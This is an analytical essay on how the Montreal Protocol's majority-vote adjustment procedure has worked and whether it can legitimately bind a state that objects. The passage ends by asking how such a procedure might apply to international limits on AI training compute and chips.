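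UNEP's *Report of the Sixth Extraordinary Meeting of the Parties* (2026) lists 151 parties at the July meeting in Bangkok, which gives an idea of normal attendance. About 114 were Article 5 parties, 36 were other states and one was the European Union. If each state had cast its own vote on an adjustment, Article 5 parties would have had more than three-quarters of the votes. At least 42 of them would have had to abstain before the requirement for a separate majority among them could affect the result. But if only 20 parties had walked out, the remaining 131 would have been too few for the meeting to decide anything. Parties can therefore block an adjustment by leaving even when they could not block it by abstaining.

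The European Union could also have made a difference in Bangkok by voting as a bloc. Only 21 of its members attended, but the rules, read literally, would still have let it cast 27 votes, because the number of votes depends on how many members are parties to the treaty, not how many attend.

### Vetoes, weighted votes and other rules for two groups

The double majority gives no single state a veto, unlike the UN Security Council, where any one of the five permanent members can stop a resolution. If all parties vote, the United States needs 24 allies from its own group to block an adjustment, or 65 from both groups combined. Only the European Union comes close to having a veto, and only while its members vote together.

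The two groups in the double majority differ in size, but within each group every country has one vote, regardless of its population, wealth or use of the chemicals. China and Tuvalu, for example, each have one vote in the Article 5 group.

The Global Environment Facility funds environmental projects in developing countries. If its governing council can't reach consensus, a decision needs the support of members representing 60% of the participating countries and 60% of total contributions. Donors that provide more than 40% of the money can therefore block a decision, however few they are. Like the Montreal Protocol's 1987 rule, the Facility's voting rule combines a count of states with a measure of their size. States gain weight in the Facility by giving money, but they gained it under the 1987 rule by using the chemicals that the treaty was meant to eliminate.

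Some commodity agreements put buyers and sellers in separate groups. The International Coffee Agreement of 2007 gives exporting countries and importing countries 1,000 votes each to share among themselves. Each member gets five basic votes, and the rest depend on how much coffee it trades, so Brazil has far more votes than a small grower. Without consensus, a decision needs 70% of the votes cast on each side. The agreement has no overall count that could make one side's threshold redundant, and neither side can gain votes by recruiting more members. Under the Protocol, a group can gain votes by adding members, but this helps it only in the overall count, and the other group can still block a decision.

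Governments nearly adopted a double majority for climate finance. *The challenge of consensus decision-making in UN climate negotiations* (Depledge, 2024) describes how they tried to agree on voting rules before and during the first conference of the UN climate convention, in Berlin in 1995. Support was growing for a rule requiring separate majorities of donor and recipient countries for financial decisions. The United States and some EU countries blocked it because they wanted those decisions made by consensus. The oil exporters' group OPEC instead proposed a three-quarters majority for all decisions. Many developing countries liked this, but donors would not accept it because they would always have been outvoted.

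The convention's members still haven't agreed on a general voting rule, so they take most decisions by consensus. The double majority would have been safer for donors than OPEC's proposal because it would have protected them as a group, but less safe than consensus because a single donor could no longer have stopped a decision.

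## How the procedure has worked in practice

The parties have adopted adjustments at seven meetings. As of mid-2026, the latest round on the Ozone Secretariat's official list, *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol*, was from 2018.

| Meeting | Main change |
|---|---|
| London, 1990 | Richer countries to end CFCs and halons by 2000 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | Richer countries to end halons by 1994, and CFCs, carbon tetrachloride and methyl chloroform by 1996 |
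| Vienna, 1995 | A lower HCFC ceiling and a 2010 deadline for methyl bromide in richer countries, and the first limits on both for Article 5 parties |
| Montreal, 1997 | Methyl bromide to end by 2005 in richer countries and by 2015 in Article 5 parties |
| Beijing, 1999 | Lower limits on the extra amounts that richer countries could produce for Article 5 parties |
| Montreal, 2007 | A faster end to HCFCs, mainly in Article 5 parties |
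| Quito, 2018 | Exceptions for a few small uses of HCFCs |

DeSombre (2000), in *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol*, points out that many of the most dramatic changes to the treaty's timetables came through adjustments rather than amendments. For CFCs, two adjustments turned the original 50% cut in richer countries into a complete phase-out by 1996.

Five of the seven rounds of adjustments came in the first ten years, and only two in the 27 years since. One reason is that the parties ran out of limits to tighten. By 2007 they had eliminated almost 95% of ozone-depleting chemicals, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Montreal Protocol MOP 19* (2007), a report on that year's meeting. Some proposals also failed. In 2005 the parties put off a European proposal to phase out methyl bromide faster in developing countries. Those countries had also strongly opposed an early suggestion,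 around 2001, to do the same for HCFCs.

### Whether anyone has voted

The parties adopted the London and Copenhagen adjustments by consensus, and Earth Negotiations Bulletin's account of the 2007 meeting describes no vote. The evidence for the rounds in between is less direct. In November 2025 the American environmental magazine Grist wrote that the parties "didn't vote on anything until 2016", which would cover every adjustment except the last, made in Quito in 2018. The Quito adjustments dealt with tiny quantities, so nobody had much reason to force a vote.

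Grist's claim that the parties voted in 2016 may be a mistake. Grist doesn't say what the vote was on, and the parties adopted no adjustment that year. Their main business was the Kigali Amendment on HFCs, which they agreed by consensus after negotiating all night, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Montreal Protocol MOP 28* (2016).

The Kigali meeting shows how the parties deal with dissent without a vote. Indonesia wanted developing countries' HFC limits to start in 2025, a year later than the draft required. Its delegate said he would not block consensus but asked the meeting to record his country's position, and Thailand and Cambodia had similar statements recorded. Russia wanted contributions to the Multilateral Fund for HFC projects to be voluntary. The European Union replied that this would undermine a very important part of the agreement. Russia and four neighbours then dropped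 the demand on condition that Russia could explain their position before the meeting considered the amendment and that the official report would include the statement.

These states disagreed with part of the text but let it pass. In a vote, they would have had to support the whole package, oppose it or abstain.

### The 2007 deal on HCFCs

The largest adjustment of the past 25 years concerned HCFCs, substitutes for CFCs that deplete less ozone. By the early 2000s, HCFC production and consumption in China and India were growing much as CFC use had grown earlier in other countries. The existing timetable did little to stop this, because Article 5 parties, including these two, faced no HCFC limit until 2016. They then had to freeze consumption at its 2015 level, and they had until 2040 to end it.

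Governments went to Montreal in September 2007 with six proposals for a faster timetable, which the US Environmental Protection Agency lists in *Recent International Developments in Saving the Ozone Layer*. Four came from developing countries, with one each from Micronesia, Mauritius and Mauritania and a joint proposal from Argentina and Brazil. The United States made the fifth, and Norway, Iceland and Switzerland jointly made the sixth.

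China, the largest producer, had been the main opponent, citing a lack of alternative technologies and the cost to its economy. Kuwait called a faster timetable unrealistic because Asian cities were growing so quickly. Russia wanted a study of the economic and technical effects first. Japan argued that controlling leaks would do as much good, and was willing to maintain payments to the Multilateral Fund but not to raise them.

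Supporters also had a climate motive, because HCFCs are strong greenhouse gases. The American delegation was keen to act on climate change outside the UN climate treaty, and some delegates said it had orders to do so before high-level climate meetings in Washington and New York. Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported estimates of the benefit ranging from 18 to 30 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, while a law article, *Landmark Agreement To Strengthen Montreal Protocol Provides Powerful Climate Mitigation*, put it at 16 billion tonnes through 2040.

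After an open discussion, a smaller group of parties negotiated behind closed doors until Friday. Much of the argument was about the baseline, the level of consumption from which each developing country would measure its cuts. The United States suggested the average of 2008 and 2009. Many developing countries wanted 2009 and 2010, or later. A country whose consumption was rising would get a higher ceiling from a later baseline, and because all of these years were still in the future, it could raise its ceiling further by using more HCFCs in the meantime. On Friday evening the group settled on 2009 and 2010 in exchange for larger cuts, and the full meeting adopted the deal that night.

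The table shows the cuts in consumption that each timetable required.

| From | Richer countries, old | Richer countries, new | Article 5 parties, old | Article 5 parties, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 65% | 75% | No limit | No limit |
| 2013 | 65% | 75% | No limit | Freeze |
| 2015 | 90% | 90% | No limit | 10% |
| 2016 | 90% | 90% | Freeze | 10% |
| 2020 | 99.5% | 99.5% | Freeze | 35% |
| 2025 | 99.5% | 99.5% | Freeze | 67.5% |
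| 2030 | 100% | 100% | Freeze | 97.5% on average |
| 2040 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Earth Negotiations Bulletin described the deal as bringing the deadline forward by ten years for both groups. For consumption in richer countries, the change was mostly nominal, because the old timetable already required a 99.5% cut by 2020 and reserved the remaining 0.5% for servicing existing equipment. The only new cut in consumption was an extra 10 percentage points from 2010 to 2014, which adds up to half a year of baseline consumption. Richer countries also had to phase out production, which the old timetable only required them to freeze.

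Developing countries gave up far more. The old timetable allowed them to consume at their 2015 level from 2016 to 2039, a total of 24 years' worth. The new one allows the equivalent of 8.7 years at their 2009–2010 level over the same period. That is a 64% reduction if their consumption had stayed flat after 2010, and a larger one if it had kept growing.

In return, developing countries got a promise that money from the Multilateral Fund would be "stable and sufficient" to cover all the extra costs of switching away from HCFCs, but the decision named no sum. Argentina and Brazil had argued for a legal link between the money and the new limits. Richer parties also promised to take every practicable step to transfer substitutes and technology on fair terms.

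The donors roughly kept the first part of the promise, which was stable funding. They had agreed to $470.4 million for 2006 to 2008, and they later agreed to $450 million for 2012 to 2014 and $507.5 million for 2015 to 2017. Whether this was sufficient is harder to say, because the Fund itself helps decide which costs count. The Fund now also pays for cutting HFCs, and by October 2026 it had approved $174.5 million for first-stage plans in 91 countries, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026). In November 2026 the parties approved $695 million for the next three years, according to EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026). That is 28% less than the $965 million for 2024 to 2026.

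### Whether the possibility of a vote produces consensus

Many people who work on environmental treaties think a voting rule has its greatest effect when no vote is held. Melissa Blue Sky, a lawyer at the Center for International Environmental Law, told Grist that the threat of a vote is the only reason consensus works. *Obstructionist Tactics in Decision Making* (2024), a briefing on the plastics treaty talks, makes a similar argument, citing the 2023 high seas treaty, where one country had reservations about the text but chose not to call for a vote.

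The possibility of a vote can influence the talks even when a vote is unlikely. Suppose a state values keeping the current limits at 0 and losing a vote on a stricter limit at −10. If the others can't call a vote, the state has no reason to accept a compromise worth less than 0. But if it sees a 30% chance that they will call a vote and win, holding out is worth −3 on average, so it should accept anything better than that. The influence shrinks if decades without a vote convince states that the majority will never call one.

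A dispute over committee seats offers the clearest support. In November 2025 the parties couldn't agree on who should represent Eastern Europe on the Implementation Committee, which deals with states that break their limits. The committee could not meet without its full ten members, so the parties had to hold an extraordinary meeting in Bangkok in July 2026, where a secret ballot was a real prospect. The Ozone Secretariat's *Rules applicable to the election of the officers* explains how a ballot would work, including how delegates should replace a spoiled ballot paper, and notes that until then the parties had always filled these seats without a vote. The Eastern European states were still consulting on the morning of the meeting, but they reached an agreement, and the parties filled the seats by acclamation in about an hour.

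According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Highlights and images for 14 July 2026* (2026), delegates were relieved to avoid an "unprecedented vote". (If "unprecedented" covers all votes under the Protocol, Grist's claim about 2016 is wrong, but the word may refer only to elections for this committee.) The timing suggests that the ballot helped force a deal. However, the states also had eight more months to negotiate, and everyone wanted the committee working again. Much less is at stake in a committee seat than in a limit on a national industry.

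The 2007 deal is harder to interpret. Developing countries resisted a faster HCFC timetable in 2001 and accepted one in 2007 under the same voting rule, so the rule alone can't explain the different outcome. Perhaps the likely result of a vote had changed. In 2001 a proposal would probably have failed to win a majority of Article 5 parties. By 2007 several of them were sponsoring proposals, and others, including Nigeria, Cambodia and Zimbabwe, spoke in favour. China had no veto and could no longer count on its group to block a faster timetable.

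But China received a late baseline and commitments on funding and technology, which the majority would have had little need to offer if China had agreed mainly out of fear of losing a vote. A majority could have voted for new limits in Montreal, but it couldn't have converted Chinese factories, and without the promised help China could have reported that it was unable to comply.

Russia fits the voting explanation better. It complained that the new timetable would be hard to meet and had no claim on the Multilateral Fund, but it accepted the timetable anyway. It had little hope of blocking the change in a voting group that the European Union dominated. However, Russia also had less at stake than China, because the deal barely changed the consumption limits for Russia's group.

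In some cases, a voting rule has also done little. A majority can adopt resolutions in the UN Environment Assembly, where governments discuss environmental policy, but *The Consensus Syndrome* reports that members still water down or withdraw drafts that fail to win consensus. The parties to the Montreal Protocol could also have voted on the HFC amendment, yet the talks took seven years, and for several of those years the parties couldn't agree to set up a negotiating group. The threat of a vote was weaker than it would be for an adjustment, because an outvoted state didn't have to ratify the amendment.

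A better comparison comes from 2015, when the parties to several chemicals treaties met together in Geneva. India objected to adding white asbestos to the Rotterdam Convention, which requires exporters of listed chemicals to get the importing country's consent. Adding a chemical to that treaty takes consensus, so India's objection blocked the listing, according to EnviroNews Nigeria's *Triple Cops*. India also objected to adding the wood preservative pentachlorophenol to the Stockholm Convention, but that treaty allows a vote, and the parties voted to add it. The vote didn't bind India, which accepts new listings only by ratifying them. Because the parties actually voted, the case also doesn't show that the power to vote would have been enough by itself to persuade India to agree.

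### Money, trade and substitutes

The Multilateral Fund explains more of the 2007 outcome than the voting rule does. By then it had received over $2 billion in pledges, and developing countries had nearly finished the CFC projects it funded. Some delegates feared that without a new task, donors would stop replenishing the Fund or merge it into the Global Environment Facility. Many developing countries therefore saw tighter HCFC limits as a way to keep receiving money, whereas stricter treaty obligations are normally only a burden.

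The Fund also gives donors some control over what they pay for, because they hold half the seats on the executive committee that approves its projects. DeSombre reports that at its third meeting the committee rejected all the work programmes submitted by the agencies running the projects, because the programmes were confusing and overlapped. Having this control may make donors more willing to promise "sufficient" money.

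The Protocol's restrictions on trade with non-parties had little effect on outsiders when few states had joined. As membership grew, a state outside the treaty lost most of its possible suppliers and customers. The restrictions' main effect is to encourage states to join and ratify amendments, but they also support adjustments, because a party that left the Protocol to escape an adjustment would lose trade with every remaining party.

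A large producer with a big home market, such as China, could bear that loss more easily than a small importer. Smuggling also weakens the restrictions. In 2007, delegates heard an estimate that 20% of the trade in ozone-depleting chemicals was illegal.

The last explanation is that the chemicals were relatively easy to replace. The United States had restricted some uses of CFCs before the treaty, which pushed American companies to look for substitutes. DeSombre describes how DuPont, the major CFC manufacturer, and an industry group then came to support international limits. They wanted foreign competitors to face the same rules they did, and a company with a substitute to sell would gain customers abroad. DeSombre warns that these conditions were partly luck and that other environmental problems may not share them.

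These explanations are compatible. Substitutes lowered the cost of each adjustment, the Fund moved much of the remaining cost to richer countries, and trade restrictions made leaving the Protocol unattractive. Most states therefore had reasons to agree before the delegates met. The voting rule probably mattered most for the few that didn't, because it limited how much they could demand.

### Climate talks without a voting rule

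The UN climate talks look like a natural test of this view, since they cover a similar problem and the countries involved have never agreed on a general voting rule. In *To reform climate COPs, we should start with the voting rules*, Depledge argues that without one, very small groups of countries have outsize influence because they can weaken a decision by threatening to obstruct it. She thinks a voting rule would almost certainly have produced stronger decisions, and suggests requiring either a very large majority, such as seven-eighths of countries, or a double majority of developed and developing countries.

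The lack of a voting rule doesn't give every country a dependable veto either. In 2010 the president of the climate talks in Cancún overruled Bolivia's objection and declared consensus. In 2023 that year's president adopted the main decision while the small island states were out of the room. Without an agreed way to count, much depends on how the president judges the mood and on how many countries object. A country that objects under the Montreal Protocol at least knows how many votes would defeat its objection.

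But the comparison can't isolate the effect of voting. Fossil fuels power most of the world's economy, and some countries depend on selling them. Only a few companies made CFCs, and several of them also developed the replacements. The climate treaty also lacks trade restrictions like the Protocol's. Depledge herself told Grist that the lack of voting is not the main reason for slow progress.

A majority vote at a climate conference could adopt stronger wording, but it couldn't impose a stricter limit on a state that objected, as a Montreal Protocol adjustment can. Many climate conference decisions create no legal obligations, and changes to the climate treaty need ratification.

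The difficulty of climate change also helps explain why the climate talks have no agreed voting rule. Governments accepted Article 2(9) in 1987 for a treaty that covered eight chemicals. Saudi Arabia and Kuwait opposed a voting rule in the climate talks because they expected to lose votes on matters central to their economies. If states accept majority votes only where the stakes are modest, treaties with voting rules will tend to do better even if the rules have no effect.

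### No state has been outvoted

No party is known to have lost a vote on an adjustment, so nobody knows whether an outvoted state would comply, or whether the others would press it to comply. The seven adjustments also don't show how many proposals governments dropped because they expected to lose, or because they expected to win and feared the consequences.

The closest case is Russia, which couldn't meet a limit it had accepted. The Copenhagen adjustments moved its deadline for ending CFCs from 2000 to 1996. In 1995, with its economy in collapse, Russia told the other parties that it would miss the new date. They restricted its exports of the chemicals, and donors paid to close its factories. The factories stopped making CFCs at the end of 2000, about five years late and roughly when the London timetable would have required. Russia was short of money and had not rejected the rule. A government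 that had voted no and could afford to comply might not respond to the same measures.

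## Can a majority legitimately bind a state that objects?

If a party ever lost a vote on an adjustment, the law is fairly clear that the new limit would still bind it. Bodansky (1999), in *The Legitimacy of International Governance*, argues that nothing in international law stops states from agreeing to let a majority bind them. He was replying to the French jurist Prosper Weil, who in 1983 denied that a majority of states could impose its will on the rest. The Protocol's parties agreed to be bound by majority votes on adjustments when they joined.

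Whether the majority would be right to bind the objector is a harder question. In a later chapter, *Legitimacy* (2008), Bodansky describes a legitimate institution as one that has a right to govern and doesn't rely on power alone. He asks whether a majority of the Protocol's parties should be able to compel the others to cut production. Nobody can force a large state to close its factories, so its compliance depends heavily on whether its government thinks it lost the vote fairly.

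In a democracy, people accept losing votes partly because they see themselves as one community and trust the winners not to mistreat the losers. States trust each other much less. A majority of states may also represent a minority of the world's people, and many of the governments casting votes never won a free election. So winning a vote among states gives the winners little moral authority by itself. The usual defence of a rule like Article 2(9) is that the losing state agreed to it beforehand.

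### The argument from advance consent

Written out in steps, the defence goes like this:

1. The state joined the treaty freely.
2. The treaty already contained the voting procedure.
3. The procedure covers only chemicals that the treaty already controls.
4. A state that dislikes the result can leave.
5. So the state has consented to the decisions that the procedure produces, including the ones it opposes.

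In *Nonconsensual International Lawmaking*, Helfer (2007) rejects a version of this argument. He calls an obligation "nonconsensual" whenever it binds a state that hasn't accepted that particular obligation, even if the state once accepted the procedure. His examples include adjustments. Some steps in the argument are much stronger than others, so each needs testing before we take a side.

### Whether states joined freely

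The Protocol's members put pressure on outsiders by restricting trade with them, and they offered money to developing countries that joined.

Helfer would still count this as consent. The European Union required several Eastern European countries to ratify certain treaties before it would admit them, and he treats those ratifications as voluntary so long as each country followed its own procedure for approving treaties. That test is reasonable for a court but weak for a moral argument, because a state can follow every domestic procedure and still have had no real choice.

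A more demanding test is whether the treaty left states that stayed out worse off than they would have been without it. The trade restrictions limited what outsiders could trade, but outsiders also got a recovering ozone layer that other countries were paying for, so the restrictions mostly reduced the advantage of free-riding. China and India clearly had a choice, because they stayed out until they got better terms. A small importer had no such leverage, so the claim that it consented freely is weaker, though probably still true.

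### What a state accepts when it accepts a procedure

Bodansky distinguishes general consent to the rules for making decisions from specific consent to a particular obligation. Similarly, a state can accept a court's authority over all future disputes of a certain kind or over a single dispute it already knows about. A state that joins the Protocol gives general consent to adjustments.

In a passage that Helfer quotes, the German international lawyer Christian Tomuschat called advance consent to majority amendments "a pure legal fiction". He reasoned that a state can't have accepted the substance of changes that nobody has drafted yet.

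He is right about the substance, but the argument doesn't need it. Two companies that agree to arbitration haven't agreed to lose, but most people still think the loser should pay, because it accepted a duty to obey the result. Step 5 therefore claims too much. It should say only that the state has consented to *be bound by* decisions it opposes, which is weaker than saying it consented to the decisions and is all the defence requires.

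Even the weaker claim depends on how well the state could foresee what it might have to obey. Helfer objects that most treaties don't openly point towards steadily growing obligations, so a state that joins one hasn't knowingly agreed to them. Unusually, the preamble of the *1987 Montreal Protocol* (1987) names the elimination of ozone-depleting emissions as the ultimate objective. Because a limit can't go below zero, a government joining in 1989 could work out the worst a majority might do to it under Article 2(9), which was to ban eight chemicals completely with little more than a year's warning. It didn't know whether or when that would happen, but it could estimate the most it would lose.

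States that join the UN agree to carry out the Security Council's decisions on peace and security, and their consent has no such ceiling. For decades the Council used its binding powers only in particular crises. Then, less than three weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, it passed Resolution 1373, which required every member to criminalise the financing of terrorism and freeze terrorists' assets. As Helfer points out, the Council took the core of the resolution from a convention that only four states had ratified. Few people objected to the aim, but a government that joined the UN in the 1950s could hardly have guessed that it was agreeing to let a body of fifteen states make criminal legislation for the whole world.

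Restricting a power to one subject doesn't always keep its use predictable. The whaling convention's stated purpose was the "orderly development of the whaling industry", but its commission eventually banned commercial whaling. The commission was still regulating whaling, though for nearly the opposite purpose, and Bodansky lists this as a puzzle about legitimacy. The Montreal Protocol's adjustments haven't departed from its purpose in this way. The 2007 deal on HCFCs had a strong climate motive, but the Protocol's preamble already mentioned the chemicals' climatic effects.

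### How long consent lasts

Bodansky's main worry is that as international bodies take over decisions that national governments used to make, general consent given years earlier may not be enough to justify them. When these bodies decided little, it hardly mattered that a state had accepted their procedures only in a general way. After a state consents, the facts change, as do its government and the other members. For example, a state that joined when there were 60 members may be outvoted after membership has grown to 198.

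Defenders of binding majority votes can answer that constitutions also bind people who never voted for them. The comparison is limited, because citizens can usually replace the legislators who make laws under a constitution, but one state can't replace the meeting of the parties.

A better answer is that the Protocol's members have renewed their consent. The London Amendment rewrote the voting rule, and 197 of the 198 parties ratified it. States that ratify the Kigali Amendment accept future adjustments to their HFC limits after decades of seeing how adjustments work, so the relevant consent is much more recent than 1987. Bodansky's worry would apply more strongly to a treaty that states joined once and never had occasion to reconsider.

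### The right to leave

Under Article 19 of the *1987 Montreal Protocol*, a party can leave on a year's notice, without giving a reason, once four years have passed since it took on the first CFC limit.

The four-year wait before a party can give notice of withdrawal may have been longer for developing countries, whose CFC freeze began only in July 1999. If a country "assumed" the limit when the freeze started to apply to it, a developing country that joined in 1989 couldn't have given notice until July 2003. If it assumed the limit when it joined, it could have given notice much earlier. The difference no longer matters, since every party has now passed the four years on either reading.

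Leaving is lawful, but a state has to leave the whole treaty to escape one adjustment. It loses its vote, any claim on the Multilateral Fund and its trade in the controlled chemicals with the remaining parties, which are all the other states. It also remains responsible for any violations from before its departure. Helfer thinks that states in this position will rarely leave and will more often fail to comply. He cites the economist Scott Barrett on the former Soviet states that couldn't meet their limits in the early 1990s. They had an obvious reason to stay in and miss the limits, because withdrawing would have made them even worse off and nobody had specified a penalty for noncompliance.

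Some states do use their right to leave a treaty. Japan left the whaling convention in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters, which it could do because it already had the ships, the whales and the customers. A right to leave is most useful to states that need the other members least, so step 4 protects strong states better than weak ones.

How much this damages the argument depends on why leaving would hurt the state. If it would only lose the benefits of cooperation, it has little to complain about, because it can't expect to keep them while refusing the obligations. If the others add penalties to keep it from going, its continued membership is weaker evidence of what it wants. The Protocol's trade restrictions fall between these cases, because they stop a departing state from profiting at the others' expense but also cut it off from ordinary purchases.

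### Legislatures that never see the change

So far "the state" has meant its government. But in many countries the legislature has to approve a treaty amendment before the government can ratify it. Bodansky points out that faster procedures weaken this check. Where a treaty lets states opt out of a change, as CITES does, the executive normally decides whether to opt out, so a new standard can come into force without the legislature's explicit agreement. He cites the American lawyer David Koplow, who raised the same problem in 1992 about changes to arms control agreements that bypassed the Senate.

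Adjustments go further because not even the executive can opt out. No government is known to have lost a vote on one, but seven times, delegates at an international meeting have changed their countries' legal obligations without needing any parliament's consent to the new numbers. Any grievance about how the procedure has worked so far is therefore more likely to come from a parliament than a government.

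A legislature can deal with this by deciding in advance how an adjustment will affect domestic law. Congress did so in the Clean Air Act amendments of 1990, five months after the London meeting. The U.S. Code (2021) defines the Montreal Protocol to include "adjustments adopted by Parties thereto and amendments that have entered into force", so an adjustment counts as soon as the parties adopt it, while an amendment must first enter into force. The Congressional Research Service explains that the Act obliges the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to update its schedules after either kind of change. The EPA must still write a regulation and take public comments, which gives affected companies a say, but the international limit is already settled by then.

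Congress can also withdraw part of this approval. In 1998 it told the EPA to phase out the pesticide methyl bromide no faster than the Protocol's schedule, as it stood on 21 October of that year, required. If the parties had later voted for an earlier deadline, the United States would have been obliged to meet it, but the EPA would have had no authority to speed up the phase-out. That would have protected Congress's role but denied the other parties the faster phase-out they were owed.

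### NRDC v. EPA

Methyl bromide was also the subject of the main American court case on how the parties' later decisions affect domestic law. The Protocol banned it in richer countries from 2005, except for "critical uses" that the parties agreed to allow. In December 2004 the EPA issued a rule implementing the American exemptions. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, sued, arguing that the rule permitted too much new production and violated the express terms of decisions that the parties had adopted unanimously.

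The federal appeals court in Washington first dismissed the case because it thought the NRDC had no standing to sue. On rehearing, the court withdrew that opinion, found that the NRDC did have standing, and ruled against it on the substance (D.C. Circuit, 2006). According to JURIST's *Federal appeals court upholds EPA pesticide rule despite treaty* (2006), the court held that the parties' decisions were "postratification side agreements" and not "law" within the meaning of the Clean Air Act. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Delegation to International Treaty Organizations* explains that the NRDC would therefore have lost even if the American exemptions were broader than the parties had allowed. The court worried that if such decisions were law, Congress would have given an international meeting the power to make American law, which would raise serious constitutional questions.

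Judge Edwards, concurring in *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency*, called the holding "precise and limited". The case concerned ordinary decisions of the parties, and the court didn't rule on whether judges could enforce an adjustment. An adjustment would have a firmer legal basis than a decision, because Congress named adjustments, but not decisions, in the statute's definition of the Protocol. The court also didn't decide whether Congress may give the parties' votes automatic effect, because it read the statute in a way that avoided the question.

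The case also did not settle what the United States owed other countries, because a decision can bind a country internationally even if its own courts won't enforce it. In *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), a post on the international law blog Opinio Juris, a lawyer who had served on the American delegation in 2003 and 2004 wrote that nobody there had suggested the decisions would entirely lack legal force. The EPA had described only some parts of the decisions, such as the guidelines for applying the exemptions, as political commitments. If the decisions had no legal force at all, the United States would have had no valid exemption, and its limit for 2005 would have been zero.

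Under American law, therefore, a decision can bind the United States internationally without binding American companies. A majority could oblige the United States to cut a chemical, and the advance-consent argument might justify that. Whether an American company then has to stop making the chemical depends on what Congress has told the EPA to do.

### What a veto costs everyone else

The critics question whether advance consent is enough, while others think international law already requires too much consent. Guzman argues in *The Consent Problem in International Law* (2011), and again in *Against Consent* (2012), that when every affected state has to agree, only changes that benefit all of them can pass. This blocks harmful changes, but also changes that would help nearly everyone.

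Suppose 99 states would each gain 1 from a new limit and one state would lose 5. The limit would produce a net gain of 94, but the one state can block it. The others could pay it to agree, as the Multilateral Fund does for developing countries. Guzman lists such concessions as one way states cope with the problem, but he doesn't think they're sufficient. A state that expects payment has a reason to exaggerate its losses, and other states have a reason to object too.

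The case against a veto is even stronger for pollution, because it harms people in other countries who never consented to it. If a country refuses to give up CFCs, people elsewhere are exposed to more ultraviolet light. Requiring every state's consent to a change protects that country's right to refuse but doesn't protect the people elsewhere who object to the pollution.

But majorities can also do harm. If 67 states would gain 1 unit each from a proposal and 33 would lose 3 units each, it could pass with a two-thirds majority and leave the world worse off by 32 units, because votes aren't weighted by how much each state would lose. Requiring a majority in each of two groups would stop this proposal only if the losers made up at least half of one group. Jonathan Wiener, a legal scholar quoted by Bodansky, compared the consent rule to the slow but steady tortoise and coercive lawmaking to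 a hare that runs off course more easily.

Guzman would also keep consent. His main proposal is that states should give more weight to soft law, meaning formally non-binding standards from international organisations and tribunals. He calls the European Union the great exception to the consent problem, but its members share a parliament and a court, which most treaties can't offer. His argument supports loosening the demand for consent in general, but it doesn't show that a vote like the Protocol's is the best replacement.

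Helfer is more cautious, and I think his account is the more useful for judging a particular treaty.

In his view, letting a majority bind every state deals with hold-outs, but a state that never accepted a rule is more likely to break it. States also know before they join that they could be outvoted, so they ask for something in return, such as money, weaker limits or safeguards in the voting rule.

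For Helfer, whether the tradeoff is worthwhile depends on each state's incentives once the rule exists. Terrorists look for the country with the laxest controls, so most states want strict controls if others adopt them too, and binding all of them at once does little to reduce compliance. Pollution is harder because each state does best by letting the others make the cuts. Binding an objector then works only if something else, such as trade restrictions or funding, makes compliance worthwhile. Helfer observed that environmental treaties had used these powers only where the parties already largely agreed, and that nobody had tested them on parties with fundamental divisions, which is still true of adjustments.

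### When powerful states go elsewhere

In *The Decay of Consent*, Krisch (2014) describes how the case against requiring states' consent has changed. In the 1990s, critics mostly made moral arguments, often about human rights. Since then they have talked more about results, especially about global public goods such as the ozone layer, which benefit everyone, including those who don't help pay for them. If requiring consent prevents states from protecting such goods, it seems to follow that institutions with majority voting should take over.

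Krisch has some sympathy for this view but calls it one-sided because it neglects the question of who ought to make the decision. He also doubts that majority institutions will replace consent, because powerful states tend to avoid formal bodies they can't control and instead act alone, in small groups or through informal arrangements.

Competition law is one of his examples. In a 1945 case against the aluminium company Alcoa, an American court applied US antitrust law to foreign conduct that affected the American market. Europe later partly followed this approach, and attempts to negotiate worldwide rules failed. Companies in smaller countries ended up following American and European rules that their own governments had neither accepted nor voted on.

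A small state may never have been offered a veto, and its realistic alternative to a majority vote may be a rule that a large market imposes on it. One vote in a double majority is better than that. A powerful state has much more to give up because it could otherwise act alone, so the states whose participation matters most are often the hardest to persuade.

### When the argument is strongest

For any treaty, the case for binding an objector on the strength of its earlier consent is strongest under these conditions:

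- Each state approved the voting rule itself through its normal procedure for treaties, and could have refused without punishment beyond losing the benefits of cooperation.
- The treaty limits what a majority can change and how far, so that a state can estimate its worst outcome before it joins.
- An objector that carried on as before would harm states that haven't agreed to the harm. If its choice affects only itself, the others have little reason to overrule it.
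- The states voting for a rule have to live under it too, or the states that will bear most of the cost have a separate say. The 2007 HCFC deal fell mainly on developing countries, but it could not have passed a vote without a majority of those voting.
- The parties have to seek agreement first and base the change on evidence that the objector can examine.
- States have regular occasions to renew or reconsider their consent, especially when the membership or the stakes have changed a lot.
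- A state can leave within a reasonable time, and the cost of leaving comes mainly from the benefits it gives up.
- Each national legislature has decided beforehand which changes take effect automatically and which must come back to it.

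## Which changes to AI chip rules could count as adjustments

Nobody appears to have proposed Article 2(9) voting for AI chips. Researchers have drafted several agreements, but they have written more about what the limits should be than about how states would change them. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of proposals made since 2023, covers thresholds, types of agreement and five related processes, such as auditing and verification, but none of the five is a procedure for changing the rules. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examines the Montreal Protocol alongside several arms control treaties, but mainly to learn how such agreements end. A chip version of the adjustment procedure therefore has to draw on proposals written with other procedures in mind.

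### Moving a number or adding a control

The draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, has limits, deadlines and ratings much like those that ozone adjustments can change. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants to halt progress towards AI far more capable than people until developers can make it safe. Their draft bans training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and requires approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². Any cluster of chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s must stay in a declared facility that inspectors can visit, and governments must update their lists of these clusters every 90 days.

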